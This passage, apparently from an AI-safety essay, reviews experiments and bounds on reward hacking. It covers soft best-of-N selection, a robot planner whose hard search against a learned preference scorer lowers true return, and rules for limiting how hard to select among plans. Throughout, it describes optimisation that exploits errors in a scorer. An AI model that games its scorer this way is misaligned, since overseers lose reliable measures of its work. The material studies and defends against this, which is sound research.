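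*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests a softer version of best-of-N that draws one of the N responses at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. This resembles the approximate quantilizer that draws from the top ten plans in a thousand. In one test, the score was right for 95 per cent of 60,000 responses to a single prompt, but among the top 5 per cent, higher scores went with lower true quality. With about 50 samples or more, well-tuned softening gave an average true reward about 10 per cent higher than best-of-N.

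A second test followed the design of Gao and his colleagues, with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. When best-of-N eventually got worse, the softer rule could keep the true reward at its peak. When the scores conflicted with the true rewards throughout, it was best not to select by score at all. Tuning the softer rule requires the true rewards of a sample of responses. A stronger model might supply these for chat replies, but nobody can supply them for decisive plans.

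The same work contains a theorem that, as N grows, the true reward under best-of-N either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. If this held generally, operators who saw results improve and then get worse would know that stronger selection couldn't help. But the theorem appears to be too broad. Suppose that plans are good only if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top thousandth. The chance of getting a good plan then rises from 40 per cent without selection to 61 per cent for the best of three, falls to 5 per cent for the best of 50, and rises again to 99 per cent for the best of 5,000. The conclusion holds if true value rises and falls only once along the ranking. It could fail for strategic plans if polished failures outscore decent ordinary plans but decisive plans outscore both.

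### A planner that searches against people's preferences

The experiment closest to plan selection comes from robotics, where the planner chooses between sequences of actions. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) varied how hard a simulated robot's planner searches for action sequences that get high scores from a scorer trained on preferences. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Bakshi and Bose used the language model Claude for the code, derivations and text, and they say they reviewed all of it.

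Their system works as follows.

1. A neural network learns to imitate recorded behaviour. This imitated policy plays the part of the committees.
2. At each moment, the planner makes 256 random variations on what the policy would do over the next 20 steps.
3. The scorer rates each variation. It has learned from pairs of recordings in which a person, or a program standing in for one, marked the better of the two.
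4. The planner averages the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It carries out the first action of this average and then starts again.

A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the planner favors high-scoring variations. At a high temperature all variations count almost equally, and at a very low one the planner practically takes the highest-scoring variation. The planner had exact predictions of what each variation would do in the simulator, so a bad choice usually came from an error in the scoring.

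The table shows the true return, which measures how well the robot really did. In the first two tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, simulated robots had to run or hop. In the others, a robot arm had to open a drawer or slide a plate.

| Task and labels | Imitated policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
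| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search did worse than the imitated policy in every row. The return fell most, by 76 per cent, in the drawer task with human labels. Hard search opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the imitated policy opened it in all ten of its runs. With a perfect scorer, however, hard search beat the imitated policy everywhere except in Hopper, where the plans were too short to cover later falls.

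More labels helped in some cases. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search became safe on the drawer task, scoring 948, but on the plate task the return still fell to 319. On a third task, opening a window, search always helped, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-N on single actions, using noisy copies of the imitated policy's action as candidates. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, picking the best of 16 was clearly worse than taking one noisy action at random. The return fell from 755 to 530 on the drawer task and from 878 to 375 on the plate task. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a random action at every N they tried. The value of N at which selection does harm therefore depends on the scorer, so operators can't assume that 16 is also the harmful value for plans.

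The robot arm's planner makes a new choice at each of 150 steps, so its mistakes can add up. When Bakshi and Bose looked at individual moments, hard search often improved the average true return but lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations at the worst moments. A planner that chooses 150 times is likely to reach such a moment. The drawer results therefore apply better to a plan built in many stages than to a single draw of a whole plan.

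### Why an accurate scorer failed

Bakshi and Bose labelled the recordings in the drawer task themselves. When they judged one recording better than the other, they agreed with the true ranking about 98 per cent of the time. The resulting scorer predicted new labels correctly 97 per cent of the time, better than any other scorer they trained, but planning with it gave the worst results.

The problem seems to come from the 55 of 300 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. When they used only the pairs that the labeller had decided, also in their true order, hard search never opened it. Removing 55 random pairs instead hurt performance much less. The planner apparently needed the order of the close pairs because the variations it chooses between differ only slightly.

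Experts who rate verification plans could easily have the same problem. They would agree that a sound treaty is better than an absurd one, and a scorer trained on such judgements would look accurate. But selection in the top thousandth depends on small differences between strong plans, where experts would most often say they can't tell which plan is better.

Accuracy on ordinary test pairs was also a poor guide to how well a scorer ranked the planner's own variations. One drawer scorer was 88 per cent accurate on such pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return over the planner's variations. Operators should therefore test a scorer on the plans it will have to choose between.

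Bakshi and Bose found that the true return in each task depended mainly on how far selection moved the planner from its starting distribution. Two weighting rules gave similar returns at the same distance. HalfCheetah's return was highest at the distance a quantilizer would reach by keeping roughly the top quarter, and Hopper's at the distance for roughly the top third. As the distance grew, returns on the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels fell from the start, while returns on the window task kept rising. A softer rule may therefore help mostly because it selects less, and the right amount of selection differs greatly between tasks.

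### How far a scorer can mislead

Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how much the scores can overstate the benefit of selection. Let each plan's error be its score minus its true value, and let σ be the standard deviation of these errors over the base distribution. For a quantilizer, the limit is σ√(1/q − 1). An error that is the same for every plan doesn't affect σ or the ranking.

1. Let w be a plan's selection ratio. It is 1/q for plans in the top fraction and zero for the rest, so its average over the base distribution is 1.
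2. The overstatement is the average of (w − 1) times the plan's error, with errors measured from their own average.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of the errors times the standard deviation of w. The first is σ. The second is √(1/q − 1), because the average of w² is q × (1/q)², or 1/q.

The limit is 3σ at q = 0.1, about 10σ at q = 0.01 and about 32σ at q = 0.001. In the worst case, a scorer can reach this limit. At q = 0.1, it does so if it overrates every plan in the top tenth by 3σ and underrates all the others by σ/3.

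This limit is often much lower than the earlier bound, k/q. At q = 0.01, it is about 20 points for a standard deviation of 2 points, while k/q is 200 points for an average error of 2 points. But a few large errors raise the standard deviation much more than the average. If the scorer overrates one plan in 10,000 by 100 points and scores the rest correctly, the average error is 0.01 and σ is 1. At q = 0.0001, both bounds on the loss are then 100 points.

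By the same inequality, selection can raise the average score by at most the standard deviation of the scores times √(1/q − 1). If σ is at least as large as that standard deviation, the possible error is at least as large as the apparent gain at every q. No selection rule can then guarantee an improvement, so the operators should take an unselected plan.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The guaranteed gain is the rise in the average score minus the largest possible overstatement.

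| q | Rise in average score | Guaranteed gain if σ = 2 | Guaranteed gain if σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 26.7 | 6.8 | −33.0 |
| 0.001 | 33.7 | −29.5 | −156.0 |

Of these values, the best q is 0.1 for the more accurate scorer and 0.5 for the less accurate one. A gain at q = 0.001 is guaranteed only if σ is below about 1.1 points. Under Bakshi and Bose's method for putting scores and true values on the same scale, this means the two must have a correlation above 0.99. It is hard to imagine a scorer of strategic plans that good. Selection might still help with a worse scorer, but operators couldn't be sure of that from σ alone.

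Bakshi and Bose prove that the best rule for operators who know only σ gives plans above a cutoff more weight the further they exceed it, like the cautious rule of Huang and colleagues. A quantilizer is therefore not the best rule for these operators. Quantilizers are best under Taylor's theorem because it assumes that operators know the average amount of unseen harm instead, so the best way to soften selection depends on what the operators have measured.

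The bound also offers little help against rare disasters. Suppose the operators count a catastrophe as a loss of a million points, and one plan in 100,000 would cause a catastrophe that the scorer doesn't detect. This alone makes σ more than 3,000 points, so the bound is too loose to be useful when ordinary plans differ by tens of points.

### A rule that decides how hard to search

Bakshi and Bose turned the theorem into a practical rule that estimates σ from 100 pairs of the planner's variations. A person ranks the two variations in each pair, and the rule counts how often the scorer's ranking matches. If the rankings match on 75 pairs, σ is about 71 per cent of the standard deviation of the scores, and the planner searches only as hard as this σ allows. If they match on 50 pairs or fewer, the planner doesn't search.

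The simulator did the ranking in the main test, so the 100 comparisons were always right. In the drawer and plate tasks, the rule kept 86 to 94 per cent of the imitated policy's return and succeeded in every run. With the same scorers, hard search opened the drawer in eight of ten runs and moved the plate to its goal in six.

This makes the rule the safest of the methods tested, but it didn't make search worthwhile in these tasks. With 500 synthetic labels, the rule scored 840 for the drawer and 959 for the plate. Averaging the variations without looking at their scores gave 852 and 1,051, and the imitated policy alone did better still. With human labels, the rule kept the robot's performance by not searching at all. It did improve on the imitated policy in Hopper, scoring 539 against 502.

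The rule did less well when people ranked the pairs. One author's rankings led it to rely on the scorer trained on that author's own labels, and the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. The other author's rankings made it search very little, and the drawer opened every time. Both authors called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, so the remaining pairs were mostly easy ones and made the scorer look better than it was. With a correction for ties, the drawer opened in all ten runs using the first author's rankings. Operators who check a scorer of plans should therefore use experts who had no part in training it and count the pairs those experts call ties.

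Other remedies worked in some tasks and failed in others. One was to train five scorers and lower a plan's score when they disagreed. The drawer opened in all ten runs with synthetic labels but in only one with human labels, probably because the five scorers had learned the same mistake. If five models trained on the same experts' ratings all score a verification plan highly, that is weak evidence that the plan is good.

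The most promising remedy was to collect labels on the behaviour that the planner's search produces. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, let the planner search against it, and collected another 250 labels on the resulting behaviour. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504 with the same total number of labels. Combined with the penalty for disagreement, it scored 975, which was better than the imitated policy. To apply this method to plans, experts would rate the top-scoring plans, and the scorer would be retrained on their ratings before the next round. This can correct only the mistakes that experts recognize from reading a plan.

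### From repeated tasks to a single plan

These experiments used tiles, game play, robot movements, chat replies and answers to test questions. None selected among written strategies or research plans. In each, the experimenters could repeat the task many times and compare the score with a true result. But people carry out a decisive plan only once, and its result may not be clear for years, so operators would have no past results to check the scorer against.

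The starting points also differ. The imitated policy already opened the drawer every time, so the planner had little to gain from search and could safely return to imitation. Committees' plans rarely or never solve the verification problem, so a rule that declines to search whenever the scores are doubtful would usually leave operators who need a decisive plan without one.

Research plans would be a more useful test, because other researchers can carry them out within weeks or months. Experimenters could have a model write about 8,000 plans, carry out the 80 with the highest scores (the top 1 per cent) and another 80 drawn at random, and compare the success rates. If selection doubled the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, these samples would probably be large enough to detect the difference. This would test whether a scorer of written plans can be trusted at q = 0.01, but only for plans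 whose failure would do little harm.
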